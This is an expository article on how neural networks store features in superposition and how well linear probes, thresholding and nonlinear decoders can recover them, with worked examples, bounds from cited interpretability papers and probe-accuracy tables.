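# Nonlinear readout and the recoverability of compressed features in neural networks

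## Storing a feature and reading it back

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, which later layers use in their own computations. In a mid-sized language model, the list for one word might hold 4,096 numbers. Researchers can treat this list, called the activation vector, as a single point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Those in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained networks, want to tell from this vector which properties of the input the network has detected, such as whether the text is in French, contains a question, or mentions a dog. These properties are called features. Whether anyone can read a feature from the activation vector depends on how the network stored it and on the procedure used to read it, called the decoder or readout.

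The word "feature" has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property that a large enough network would reliably have a neuron (a single coordinate of the activation vector) dedicated to. They tentatively preferred the last. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) use the broadest definition, under which a feature is any rule that assigns a number to each text. A feature then exists whether or not any network represents it, so it makes sense to ask whether a given network does.

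### Directions and the dictionary

The simplest account of storage gives each feature its own direction in the activation space. Word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in language software, supplied the famous early evidence: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen". Suppose there are m features and d dimensions. Write zᵢ for the value of feature i on the current input, and aᵢ for the vector that the network adds to the activations when that feature is active. The activation vector y is then

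y = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ + noise = Az + noise.

The matrix A, with d rows and m columns, is called the dictionary, and its columns are the feature directions. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives every column length one, a common convention under which zᵢ alone carries the strength of the feature. The noise term covers whatever the sum misses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, includes unmodelled structure in this term as well as randomness. The equation doesn't limit how complicated the features can be. Deciding that a text is sarcastic may take many layers of nonlinear computation, and only the last step, from feature values to activations, has to be a weighted sum.

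Most features are absent from most inputs. For example, a feature for Portuguese legal contracts is probably absent from a soup recipe. This property, called sparsity, is usually defined as having at most k nonzero values among the m in z. Elhage and colleagues instead fix the probability that each feature is zero. The two descriptions mostly agree when features occur independently, because if each is active with probability p, about pm are active at once.

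*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a dictionary of 65,536 directions for the 4,096-dimensional activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, or sixteen directions per dimension. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) includes a dictionary of 34 million directions for Claude 3 Sonnet, an early Anthropic model, with fewer than 300 active on an average token (a word or piece of a word). Both dictionaries come from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild activations as sparse sums of directions. Researchers choose m before training the autoencoder, so neither figure is a count of the model's actual features. The noise term may also be substantial. The Claude reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could lie outside the sum.

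### Superposition and interference

A space of d dimensions can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a network stores m features and m exceeds d, some of their directions must overlap. Storing features along overlapping directions is called superposition. The overlaps can be small, because the number of directions that are almost perpendicular to one another, within a fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with d. A network could therefore plausibly store far more features than it has dimensions.

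Superposition is easy to confuse with a different observation, that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Shi and colleagues use a rotation to separate the two. If two features each have their own neuron, their directions are perpendicular. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular, and rotating them back restores the original exactly. This case involves no superposition, because superposition depends on the angle between feature directions, which a rotation doesn't change.

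Overlap matters because of what it does to a reading. The obvious way to read feature i is to take the inner product of the activation vector with the feature's own direction, a readout that engineers call the matched filter. With unit-length directions it returns

⟨aᵢ, y⟩ = zᵢ + (the sum over all other features j of ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩zⱼ) + noise.

The first term is the desired value. The middle term is interference, and only the features active on this input contribute to it, which is why sparsity helps so much.

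Interference can help when features tend to occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. The networks gave related words overlapping directions, so an active "December" raised the reading for "Christmas", usually correctly. This does not help with unusual combinations, such as a passage about Christmas in July. Interference between features that occur independently only adds error.

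### Linear representation and linear accessibility

The equation y = Az + noise describes how a network stores features, but it doesn't determine how to read them back. Elhage and colleagues explicitly went from linear storage to linear readout, listing among the benefits of linear representations that they "make features 'linearly accessible.'" They reasoned that a neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of the activations, so it can respond to a particular direction in a single step.

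Garg and colleagues distinguish the two claims. Here f(ℓ) is the activation vector that the network produces on a text ℓ, and zᵢ(ℓ) is the value of feature i on that text.

- **Linear representation** holds if there are vectors a₁, …, aₘ such that f(ℓ) = z₁(ℓ)a₁ + … + zₘ(ℓ)aₘ for every text. In matrix form, f = Az.
- **Linear accessibility** holds, to accuracy ε on a set S of texts, if each feature i has a probe vector bᵢ such that |⟨bᵢ, f(ℓ)⟩ − zᵢ(ℓ)| < ε for every text in S.

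The first condition restricts the network and the second the readout. If the probe vectors are the columns of a matrix B, the two conditions together require every entry of BᵀAz to be within ε of the matching entry of z. Replacing Bᵀ with an arbitrary function g makes the requirement much weaker, because it then says only that some procedure recovers the features.

The probe vector bᵢ need not equal the feature direction aᵢ, and choosing a different vector can remove interference from overlapping features. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping directions in a plane, one for "cat" and one for "happy". If cat is (1, 0) and happy is (0.6, 0.8), for example, the matched filter for cat returns the cat value plus 0.6 times the happy value. The probe vector (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to the happy direction, so without noise it returns the cat value exactly. Its length is 1.25,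 so it amplifies noise by 25% relative to the matched filter.

The inference from representation to accessibility is sound as long as the directions are linearly independent, which is possible only when m is at most d. When m is larger, every linear readout has some error, because perfect reading would require BᵀA to equal the m-by-m identity matrix, which has rank m, and a product that passes through d dimensions has rank at most d. The size of the error depends on how many features are active together. Garg and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions needed for uniform accuracy grows almost as fast as k² for a linear readout, compared with k for a nonlinear one, up to logarithmic factors. Elhage and colleagues knew that superposition brings interference which a network has to tolerate or filter out, and their toy networks filter it with a nonlinearity. But the inference does not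 hold in general, although later work on probes and sparse autoencoders often assumed that it did.

Linear representation is an assumption. A network could instead store the index number and value of each active feature. Vompa notes that such a code can need even fewer dimensions, on the order of k, but a small error in an index number points to an entirely different feature. With a sum of directions, a small error changes the readings only slightly.

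### Fewer measurements than unknowns

Recovering z from y = Az means solving d equations in m unknowns, with d smaller than m. Linear algebra alone can't identify z, because if one solution exists then infinitely many do. Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that makes recovery possible by assuming that z is sparse. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the standard motivation, which comes from photography. A camera records a value for every pixel, and compression software then re-expresses the picture in a form where most coefficients are negligible and discards those. Since so much is discarded, it makes sense to take fewer measurements from the start. Magnetic resonance imaging does this, which in certain cases cuts the scan time to a sixth or less.

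Recovering z is difficult because nobody knows in advance which of its entries are nonzero. If their positions were known, only k unknowns would remain, and solving for them would be routine. *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections* (Candes and Tao, 2004) showed that a small number of random measurements is enough even without knowing the positions, and that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find the answer. For exactly sparse vectors, the number of measurements needed is on the order of k log(m/k). With m at 34 million and k at 300, that is about 3,500, multiplied by a constant that the formula doesn't specify.

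*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) relies on guarantees of this type to recover separate features from mixed activations. These guarantees fit neural networks imperfectly. Compressed sensing allows the decoder to run a whole optimisation for each input, while the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues have only one linear map and one simple nonlinearity. The toy networks also learn their own dictionary, often dropping some features altogether so that others become easier to recover.

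The guarantees also ask something of the dictionary. Suppose that two different vectors z and z′, each with at most k nonzero entries, produce the same activations. Then Az = Az′, and no decoder can tell which of them the network stored. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, and A sends it to zero. A usable dictionary must therefore never send a nonzero vector with 2k or fewer nonzero entries to zero, and if there is noise it had better not send one close to zero either. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, turned this into a number. For each s, the restricted isometry constant δₛ is the smallest value for which

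(1 − δₛ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖Ac‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖c‖²

holds for every vector c with at most s nonzero entries, where ‖c‖² is the sum of the squared entries. A small δₛ means that A roughly preserves the length of every sparse vector, even though it must crush many dense ones. If δ₂ₖ is below 1, then Az determines z uniquely among vectors with at most k nonzero entries. That is a statement about what is possible, and by itself it offers no method better than trying every combination of features. Efficient decoding algorithms come with stricter conditions on A.

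Random matrices satisfy such conditions with high probability once d is large enough. A trained network's dictionary is not a random matrix, and whether it satisfies them is hard to check because computing δₛ for a large matrix is NP-hard. Applying compressed sensing to a real network therefore assumes that training produced a dictionary with suitable geometry.

### Three directions in a plane

The smallest interesting case has m = 3 and d = 2, with three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so the inner product of any two is −½. Elhage and colleagues found this triangle among the arrangements their toy networks learned, and Shi and colleagues use it as a worked example. Feature values here are zero or positive. Without noise, each matched-filter reading is the feature's own value minus half the sum of the other two.

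| Feature values | Matched-filter readings | Readings with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, ½, 0 | ¾, 0, −¾ | ¾, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the matched filter reads it correctly but gives −½ for each of the other two. No probe vector can bring all three errors below a third. The three directions sum to zero, so any probe vector's responses to them also sum to zero, whereas the ideal responses 1, 0 and 0 sum to one. The three errors must make up the difference, so at least one of them is a third or more. Shrinking the matched filter by a third achieves this bound, with responses of ⅔, −⅓ and −⅓. The linear representation is therefore perfect, but it is not linearly accessible to any accuracy better than a third, even on inputs with a single active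 feature. Setting the original matched filter's negative readings to zero recovers all three values exactly on these inputs, whatever the active feature's strength.

That repair is no longer enough when two features are active. Two features at full strength come out at half strength, and in the third row of the table a feature active at ½ comes out as 0. The true values can still be recovered exactly whenever at least one feature is off, by subtracting the smallest of the three readings from all of them and multiplying by ⅔. For the third row this gives ⅔ × 1½ = 1, ⅔ × ¾ = ½, and 0.

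When all three features are active at equal strength, the activation vector is zero. The network produces the same vector when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart. The restricted isometry constants indicate this risk. Any two of the directions have δ₂ = ½, which guarantees unique recovery for k = 1, but all three together have δ₃ = 1, so unique recovery is not guaranteed for k = 2. Recovery with two active features worked above only because the values could not be negative. If they could, the first two features at 1 would produce the same vector as the third at −1.

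How much the collision matters depends on how often it happens. If each feature is either on or off, and is on independently one time in a hundred, all three coincide once in a million inputs. The collision would add little to an error averaged over inputs, which is the standard Prieto and colleagues use, but it violates any standard that requires accuracy on every input. The one-third error of the best linear probe can also be unacceptable or harmless, depending on the question. On inputs with at most one active feature, for example, a cut-off at ⅓ still separates "on" (⅔) from "off" (0 or −⅓) without a mistake.

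Calling a feature "unreadable" is therefore incomplete without specifying the class of decoders, the distribution of inputs and the error criterion. Shi and colleagues ask for all three before comparing claims about recovery, because results that seem to conflict often just assume different decoders, input distributions or error criteria.

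## What a linear probe can read

The reading of a linear probe with probe vector bᵢ consists of signal, interference and noise, just like that of the matched filter:

⟨bᵢ, y⟩ = ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩zᵢ + (the sum over all other features j of ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩zⱼ) + ⟨bᵢ, noise⟩.

The interference depends on the overlaps between the probe and the other features' directions, which are the off-diagonal entries of BᵀA. Shi and colleagues point out that these overlaps equal those among the feature directions only when the probe is the matched filter, bᵢ = aᵢ.

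Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, illustrates interference with five unit directions in a plane that form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have an inner product of 0.31, so when features 1 and 2 are both on at strength 1, the matched filter for feature 1 returns 1.31. If features 1 and 3 are on instead, their directions are 144 degrees apart and the same filter returns 0.19. Two features are active in both cases, but the error is 0.31 in the first and −0.81 in the second. The error therefore depends on which features are active as well as how many, and a guarantee that covers every combination takes far more dimensions than one that covers only typical combinations.

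### Accuracy on every input

Garg and colleagues study the strictest standard of linear accessibility. A linear probe must recover each feature's value to within ε on every input with at most k active features, where feature values lie between −1 and 1.

One way to meet this requirement is to use matched filters and choose unit directions whose pairwise inner products are all below ε/k in absolute value. At most k features are active, and each contributes less than ε/k, so the interference stays below ε. We still need to find how many dimensions m these directions require.

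Random directions do well here. Set each of the d entries of each direction to 1/√d or −1/√d by a coin flip. The inner product of two directions is then an average of d random signs, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, gives a probability of at most 2exp(−dμ²/2) that it exceeds μ in absolute value. There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds μ is below m²exp(−dμ²/2). This is at most 1 once d reaches 4 ln(m)/μ², which means that a suitable dictionary exists. With μ = ε/k, the sufficient number of dimensions is

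d = 4k² ln(m)/ε².

For a fixed ε, the required number of dimensions is of order k² log m. Because it grows only logarithmically with the number of features m, a network could store exponentially many features for a fixed k and still allow accurate linear readings of all of them. The requirement grows much faster with k, the number of simultaneously active features. Doubling k halves the permitted overlap, which takes four times as many dimensions.

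Showing that too many directions in too few dimensions must crowd together would not rule out a cleverer design that avoids the k², because crowded directions can still be easy to read. Garg and colleagues start from nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁, …, cₘ, a\* and b\*. With a weight of 3 on the last two, for example, the feature directions are aᵢ = cᵢ + 3a\* and the probes are bᵢ = cᵢ + 3b\*. Any two feature directions then have a cosine of about 0.9, as do any two probes, while each probe has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own feature's direction. The readings are still accurate because the shared component a\* is nearly perpendicular to every probe and so adds almost nothing to any reading.

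The probes in this design have a length of about 3.2, so they amplify noise by that factor. If all the vectors must have unit length, an accurate probe has to lie close to its own feature's direction. But the design helps with a question about sparse autoencoders, which learn one set of vectors for reading features and another for rebuilding the activations. Researchers have wondered which set holds the true feature directions. Garg and colleagues treat the first set as probe vectors and the second as feature directions, so the two need not match.

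The lower bound uses the matrix BᵀA and makes no assumption about how the feature directions are arranged. An off-diagonal entry is large if its absolute value exceeds ε/k. If the probes meet the standard, each row has fewer than 2k large entries. Otherwise, some row i would have at least k large entries with the same sign. An input with only k of the corresponding features on, all at full strength, would then push the reading of feature i past ε in absolute value, even though feature i is off.

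The rest of the proof shows that such a row must exist if d is too small. BᵀA has rank at most d, and its diagonal entries are close to 1, since each probe must respond correctly to its own feature. A theorem of Noga Alon shows that an n-by-n matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries below η in absolute value has rank at least of order log(n)/(η² log(1/η)). With η set to about ε/k, this bound is roughly k² log(n)/log k. If d is smaller than that, every group of n features includes at least one pair with a large off-diagonal entry.

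One large entry is harmless, however, and the proof needs 2k of them in a single row. Garg and colleagues get them from Turán's theorem, a classical result about networks of points and lines. Draw a line between two features whenever either one's probe has a large response to the other. Every group of n features then contains a line, and Turán's theorem implies that a network with this property has at least m²/(2n) − m/2 lines. For n = m/(4k + 1) this comes to 2km lines, or an average of 2k large entries per row. Some row must reach the average, which contradicts the assumption that the probes meet the standard. So d has to be at least of order

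(k²/log k) · log(m/k),

which matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors. Giving each probe a bias and an activation function barely changes this.

The lower bound shows that with too few dimensions, whatever the directions and probes, at least one feature is misread on at least one combination of active features. One such error is enough to fail the standard, so the theorem still allows nearly all probes to work on nearly all inputs. Shi and colleagues caution that average accuracy under a particular distribution of inputs can behave quite differently.

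### Accuracy on typical inputs

In one example, m = 4,096 features share d = 512 dimensions, or eight features per dimension, with feature directions drawn at random from the unit sphere. Active features have the value 1, and there is no noise.

The inner product of two random directions has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, here about 0.044. If k features are active, their contributions to the matched-filter reading of another feature have random signs and mostly cancel. Their variances sum to k/d, so the interference has standard deviation √(k/d), which is about 0.28 for k = 40 and 0.40 for k = 80.

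An adversary can choose the active features so that the matched filter fails. In this example, the inner products between a given feature's direction and the 40 others that overlap with it most add up to about 4.7. If exactly those 40 features are active, the matched filter for the given feature returns about 4.7 even though that feature is absent. The lower bound depends on failures of this kind. But there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ sets of 40 features, so inputs that activate features without regard to their directions will almost certainly never produce this one.

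Vompa turns the observation into a theorem. Fix a set of k active features first, and then draw the directions at random, independently of the feature values. The probability that the interference on a given feature reaches t is at most 2exp(−dt²/(2k)). Adding this up over all m features shows that every reading is within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

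For fixed ε and δ, the number of dimensions is of order k log m, so doubling the number of active features k only doubles the number of dimensions.

Vompa's proof reserves a fixed share of the permitted error ε for noise, and the amount of noise that the guarantee allows shrinks slowly as m grows, in proportion to 1/√(log m). The fixed share is a convenience of the proof. In practice, the variances of the noise and the interference add. If noise alone gave the readings in the example a standard deviation of 0.2, the total standard deviation at k = 40 would be √(0.078 + 0.04), or about 0.34. Vompa also simulated noiseless matched-filter readings for up to 24 active features, with 40,000 trials for each combination of settings. A Gaussian approximation of the interference predicted the failure rate more accurately as failures became rarer.

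A bound of order k log m is consistent with a lower bound of order k² because the two results fix the active features at different stages. Garg and colleagues fix the dictionary first, so their guarantee must hold for every set of k active features, including the worst one for that dictionary. Vompa fixes the active features first, so they can't be chosen to take advantage of overlaps in the dictionary. Extending Vompa's high-probability bound to every set at once means adding up the failure probabilities of all the sets, of which there are at most (em/k)ᵏ, where e is about 2.718. The logarithm of that number is about k ln(m/k). Substituting it for ln(2m/δ) gives a bound of order k² log(m/k), where the extra factor of k comes from covering every set.

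Vompa fixes the set of active features before drawing a random dictionary, whereas a trained network already has its dictionary when it receives its inputs. An averaging argument mostly resolves this mismatch. If each set of active features fails for at most 1% of dictionaries, then at least 90% of dictionaries work for at least 90% of sets. A typical random dictionary therefore works for most inputs, provided that the inputs do not favour the sets on which it fails.

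The running example also shows how large the constants are. The table gives the number of dimensions needed under each argument to keep errors below ½ when 40 of 4,096 features are active. The last row omits the sum over features because it concerns a single feature.

| What has to be accurate | Dimensions that suffice, by the proof |
|---|---|
| All readings, for every set of 40 active features | 213,000 |
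| All readings, for one fixed set, with 99% probability | 4,360 |
| One named feature's reading, for one fixed set, with 99% probability | 1,700 |

With 4,096 dimensions, every feature could have its own dimension and there would be no interference, yet two of the three figures are larger than that. The bounds describe how the requirement grows with k and m, but they are a poor guide to how wide a particular layer needs to be.

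### How well one probe separates on from off

Someone who trains a probe for a single feature usually cares more about whether it can tell inputs with the feature from inputs without it than about the error across all 4,096 features. A common measure of this is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random input with the feature gets a higher reading than a random input without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect separation.

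In the running example, the AUC follows from the signal-to-interference ratio, which is the feature's value z divided by the standard deviation of the interference. The difference between a reading with the feature and one without it has mean z and a standard deviation √2 times that of the interference. If we treat this difference as Gaussian, the AUC is Φ(ratio/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

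| | k = 40 | k = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the interference | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Feature of size 1: ratio | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Feature of size 1: AUC | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Feature of size 0.1: ratio | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Feature of size 0.1: AUC | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The probe easily detects the feature at full strength, even with 80 features active. At a tenth of that strength, with the other features still at full strength, the probe can barely detect it, because the interference comes from the other features and does not shrink with the signal. Reducing the interference tenfold would take a hundred times as many dimensions, or 51,200, far more than the 4,096 that would remove the overlaps altogether. The activation vector still contains the weak feature's value, since an iterative decoder can recover all the active features in this example exactly.

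Each feature can also have a high AUC without the readings revealing which features are active. An AUC of 0.99 is good for testing whether one feature is active, but much less impressive for picking out 40 active features from 4,096. At k = 40, on average more than 20 of the 4,056 inactive features read higher than any given active one. The highest inactive reading is typically about 1, as high as an active feature's.

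In an often-repeated comparison, a nonlinear decoder needs about 920 dimensions for a million features (m) with 100 active at once (k), and a linear one needs about 20,000. These numbers come from k ln(m/k) and (k²/ln k) ln(m/k), assuming that the unknown constants in front of them equal one, which nobody has shown. The upper-bound proof, whose constants are known, requires 2.2 million dimensions at an error of ½, which is more than one per feature. Garg and colleagues state the lower bound only for an allowed error ε above √5 · k^1.5/√m, which is about 2.2 here. Feature values lie between −1 and 1, so a probe that always returned zero would never be wrong by more than 1. The theorem therefore covers only error levels that this trivial probe already meets, and it doesn't support the 20,000 figure.

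Linear probes would still be useful with only 920 dimensions. For random directions, the interference would have a standard deviation of √(100/920), or about 0.33, and a single probe would detect a full-strength feature with an AUC of about 0.98. But if the readings must be right on every input, the number of dimensions needed grows nearly as fast as k² for linear readout, compared with k for nonlinear readout.

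### What training the probe adds

The readings in the example come from matched filters, but researchers usually train a probe on labelled activations. Training might remove the interference, as a well-chosen probe did for "cat" and "happy".

A result from Shi and colleagues seems at first to support this hope. For uncorrelated features of equal variance and no noise, they derive lower bounds on the squared error of a linear readout, summed over all features and measured in units of one feature's variance. The bound is m − d for any linear readout and m(m − d)/d for the matched filter. Both bounds are reached when the directions are spread as evenly as possible, in an arrangement called a tight frame. The matched filter's error is then m/d times that of the best linear readout, or eight times in the running example.

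However, the best linear readout gains almost nothing over the matched filter. In a tight frame, it is just the matched filter multiplied by d/m. The raw matched filter has such a large squared error because its interference is present on every input, while the feature itself is usually absent. Shrinking all readings to an eighth reduces that error, but it also shrinks the signal to an eighth and leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged, so the AUC stays the same.

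For random directions, training the probe improves the separation a little, because interference is somewhat stronger along some directions of the activation space than others. The best probe gives more weight to the directions where it is weak. A standard random-matrix calculation shows that this multiplies the squared signal-to-interference ratio by about m/(m − d). For m = 4,096 and d = 512, the factor is 1.14, which raises the ratio itself by 7%. The AUC rises from 0.96 to 0.97 for a full-strength feature with 80 active features, and from 0.60 to 0.61 for the weak feature among 40 active ones.

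Better-placed directions wouldn't help much either. The sum of the squared inner products of m unit directions, over all ordered pairs of distinct directions, is at least m(m − d)/d. The typical overlap in the example therefore cannot fall below 0.041. Random directions give 0.044, so the largest possible reduction is the same 7%. For features that occur independently and with equal strength, random directions with matched filters are close to the best that any dictionary and linear probe can achieve on average.

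The factor m/(m − d) is large when there are only slightly more features than dimensions. For 600 features in 512 dimensions, it is about 6.8. A trained probe can also gain a lot when a few strong or frequent features cause most of the interference, because it can be perpendicular to up to d − 1 chosen directions. The running example has no such small group, since its interference comes from thousands of equally strong features.

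The same readings can look poor or excellent depending on the score. R², a common alternative to the AUC, is the share of a feature's variance that the readout explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The minimum error of m − d implies that the best linear readout has an average R² of d/m. In the example this is 0.125, however few features are active. Yet at k = 40 the same readings have an AUC of 0.99. R² is low because a feature that is on for about 1% of inputs has a variance of only about 0.01, while the interference has a variance of 0.08 on all inputs. A linear probe detects the feature almost every time in this case, although many researchers would take an R² of 0.125 to mean that it is barely represented.

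### When features occur together

The discussion of typical inputs so far assumes that which features are active is independent of the dictionary's geometry. Training can break this assumption in either direction. If two features rarely occur together, a network can give them opposite directions with little harm, as Shi and colleagues note. If a network instead gives related features similar directions, a feature's neighbours are likely to be active alongside it. The set of 40 with a combined overlap of 4.7 is extremely unlikely for random directions, but something like it could be an ordinary input to such a network.

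The Wikipedia word lists that Prieto and colleagues compressed are a good test of this because the features and their correlations are known. The features are the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words. Each sample covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and a word's value is 1 if it appears anywhere in them. An autoencoder compresses the 10,000 values into between 200 and 1,000 dimensions, depending on the experiment. It then reconstructs them with matched filters followed by a bias and a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The training set had about 1.6 million samples.

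They explain why interference can help by starting with an autoencoder without the ReLU. Its reconstruction of feature i is ‖aᵢ‖²zᵢ plus interference, and training no longer forces the directions to have length one. Suppose that the feature values, after subtracting their averages, lie in a d-dimensional subspace of the full m-dimensional space. The best linear autoencoder then reconstructs them perfectly, so the interference must equal (1 − ‖aᵢ‖²)zᵢ. If a feature's direction has a squared length of 0.3, the feature supplies 30% of its own reading and the other features supply 70%. This is called constructive interference.

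This solution also allows smaller weights. The squared lengths of all the directions add up to d, compared with about m if every feature has a direction of length one and the ReLU filters out the interference. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, therefore favours constructive interference, and so does a tight bottleneck. Prieto and colleagues trained a ReLU autoencoder on 12 features whose correlations form a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, it arranged the features in a circle that followed the correlations. With six to ten, it mostly stored them in opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the negative interference.

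Real text produced both strategies in one network. No month word had a direction perpendicular to the others, yet a linear decoder trained to read the months reached an R² of 0.98. For independent features, the d/m limit would be only 0.1 even with the largest bottleneck, which had 1,000 dimensions. The word "Beatles" had an R² close to zero when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, "Beatles" and the band members' surnames had R² values above 0.5, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages containing it.

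The number of active features also stops being a reliable guide to how well linear readings work. When Prieto and colleagues lengthened the passages, which put more words into each sample, a linear probe reproduced a larger share of the autoencoder's output, even though linear readings should have become worse under the √(k/d) rule. The probe did better because longer passages made the correlations stronger and fewer underlying dimensions accounted for most of the variation.

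When a probe relies on constructive interference, its output depends partly on features that tend to occur with the one it is meant to detect. Suppose a feature has ten companions, each with an inner product of 0.1 with the feature's probe. If the feature and all its companions are active at strength 1, the probe returns 2. It returns 1 if only the feature is active, but also if only the companions are, so no threshold can distinguish these last two cases. A probe trained on examples of both could learn to ignore the companions, but training on text where they nearly always accompany the feature provides little pressure to do so. The resulting probe would score well on a test set from the same source but fail when the feature appeared without its usual companions.

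The autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues made the same tradeoff. A negative bias and the ReLU kept the network from outputting "Christmas" when related words appeared without it, but they also reduced the output to 0.2 when "Christmas" occurred alone, where the correct value is 1. Words that the network reconstructed badly, with an R² below 0.3, still formed clusters by meaning. A word's direction can therefore be similar to those of related words even when the network keeps too little information to tell whether that word is present.

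These small autoencoders are trained to record which words occurred, and language models are trained to do more than this. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters, and the circle of months, in a two-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models. But they had trained it to list the words seen so far, which is much the same task as the autoencoders had.

Even in this favourable setting, constructive interference made only a minority of the stored words linearly readable. In an 800-dimensional autoencoder, with a threshold of 0.5 for successful recovery, a linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words were recoverable only with a nonlinear decoder.

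## Reading with a single threshold

The simplest nonlinear decoder sets small matched-filter readings to zero, on the assumption that they are probably interference. A single neural network layer can do this. Thresholding gives much better estimates of a feature's value than the raw readings do, but it does little to help determine whether the feature is active.

### Hard and soft thresholding

Hard thresholding leaves a reading r unchanged if its absolute value exceeds a threshold β, and otherwise returns zero. Soft thresholding also returns zero for small readings, but it moves all the others towards zero by β. Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, derive both rules from a tradeoff between staying close to the reading and keeping the estimate sparse. Soft thresholding returns the value x that minimises

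½(x − r)² + β|x|.

For positive x, the slope of this expression is x − r + β, which is zero at x = r − β. If r is between 0 and β, that point is negative, so the minimum is at x = 0 instead. Hard thresholding replaces the penalty β|x| with a fixed penalty for any nonzero x, so it either sets a reading to zero or leaves it unchanged.

When feature values can't be negative, a negative estimate is always wrong. Requiring x to be at least zero gives one-sided soft thresholding, which returns max(r − β, 0). A ReLU with a bias of −β computes exactly this function. For β = 0.5, the three rules give:

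| Reading | Hard | Soft | One-sided soft (ReLU with bias −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A ReLU layer with weights Aᵀ and biases of −β therefore applies the matched filter and a threshold to all m features at once. The equivalence holds only if the biases are negative or zero, as *A Sparse Coding Interpretation of Neural Networks and Theoretical Implications* (2021) points out. A bias of +0.2, for example, turns a reading of 0 into an estimate of 0.2, so absent features would look slightly active. Restricting features to nonnegative values loses no generality, because a feature that takes both signs can be treated as two nonnegative features with opposite directions.

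Soft thresholding shrinks the readings it keeps. In the regular pentagon of feature directions, for example, a threshold of 0.31 removes the interference that one full-strength feature causes in its neighbours, but it also lowers the feature's own reading from 1 to 0.69. The next layer can multiply by 1.45 to restore the 1, but a feature at half strength then comes out at 0.28 instead of 0.5.

Papyan and colleagues describe a better repair, called debiasing. The decoder uses the threshold only to select the active features, then fits their values to the activation vector by least squares. This works well if the decoder has selected the right features. But the fit depends on which features it selected, so each input requires a new calculation, which a single layer with fixed weights can't do.

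### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues give an example small enough to work out by hand. A single number y stores two features with directions +1 and −1, so y = z₁ − z₂. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The table shows two ways of estimating z₁ from y.

| Active features | Probability | y | Best linear estimate of z₁ | ReLU estimate of z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
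| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | p | 0 |
| Only feature 1 | p(1 − p) | 1 | p + ½ | 1 |
| Only feature 2 | p(1 − p) | −1 | p − ½ | 0 |
| Both | p² | 0 | p | 0 |

The two features contribute equally to the variance of y, so the best linear estimate explains half the variance of z₁ (R² = ½) for every p. Making the features rarer doesn't help, because it reduces the variances of the signal and the interference by the same factor.

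The ReLU estimate is wrong only when both features are active. Its squared error is then 1, so its average squared error is p². Dividing by the variance of z₁, which is p(1 − p), gives

R² = 1 − p/(1 − p).

For p = 0.01 this is 0.99. The advantage shrinks as the features become less sparse. At p = ⅓ the ReLU and linear estimates both explain half the variance, and above that the ReLU estimate does worse.

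When a ReLU follows, such a code has a lower error than storing only one feature whenever p is below ½. Its total expected squared error is 2p², compared with p for storing only feature 1 and always returning 0 for feature 2. Elhage and colleagues found the same arrangement in a small network they trained to store five features in two dimensions, with each feature absent 80% of the time. The network placed the four most important features in two opposite pairs and did not store the fifth.

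Suppose we only want to know whether feature 1 is active. A linear classifier can classify it as active when y is above ½ and inactive otherwise. This is right in the first three rows of the table and wrong in the last, so the error rate is p², or one input in 10,000 for p = 0.01. The ReLU estimate is more accurate than the linear one, but it exceeds ½ on the same inputs, so a classifier that uses it makes the same mistakes.

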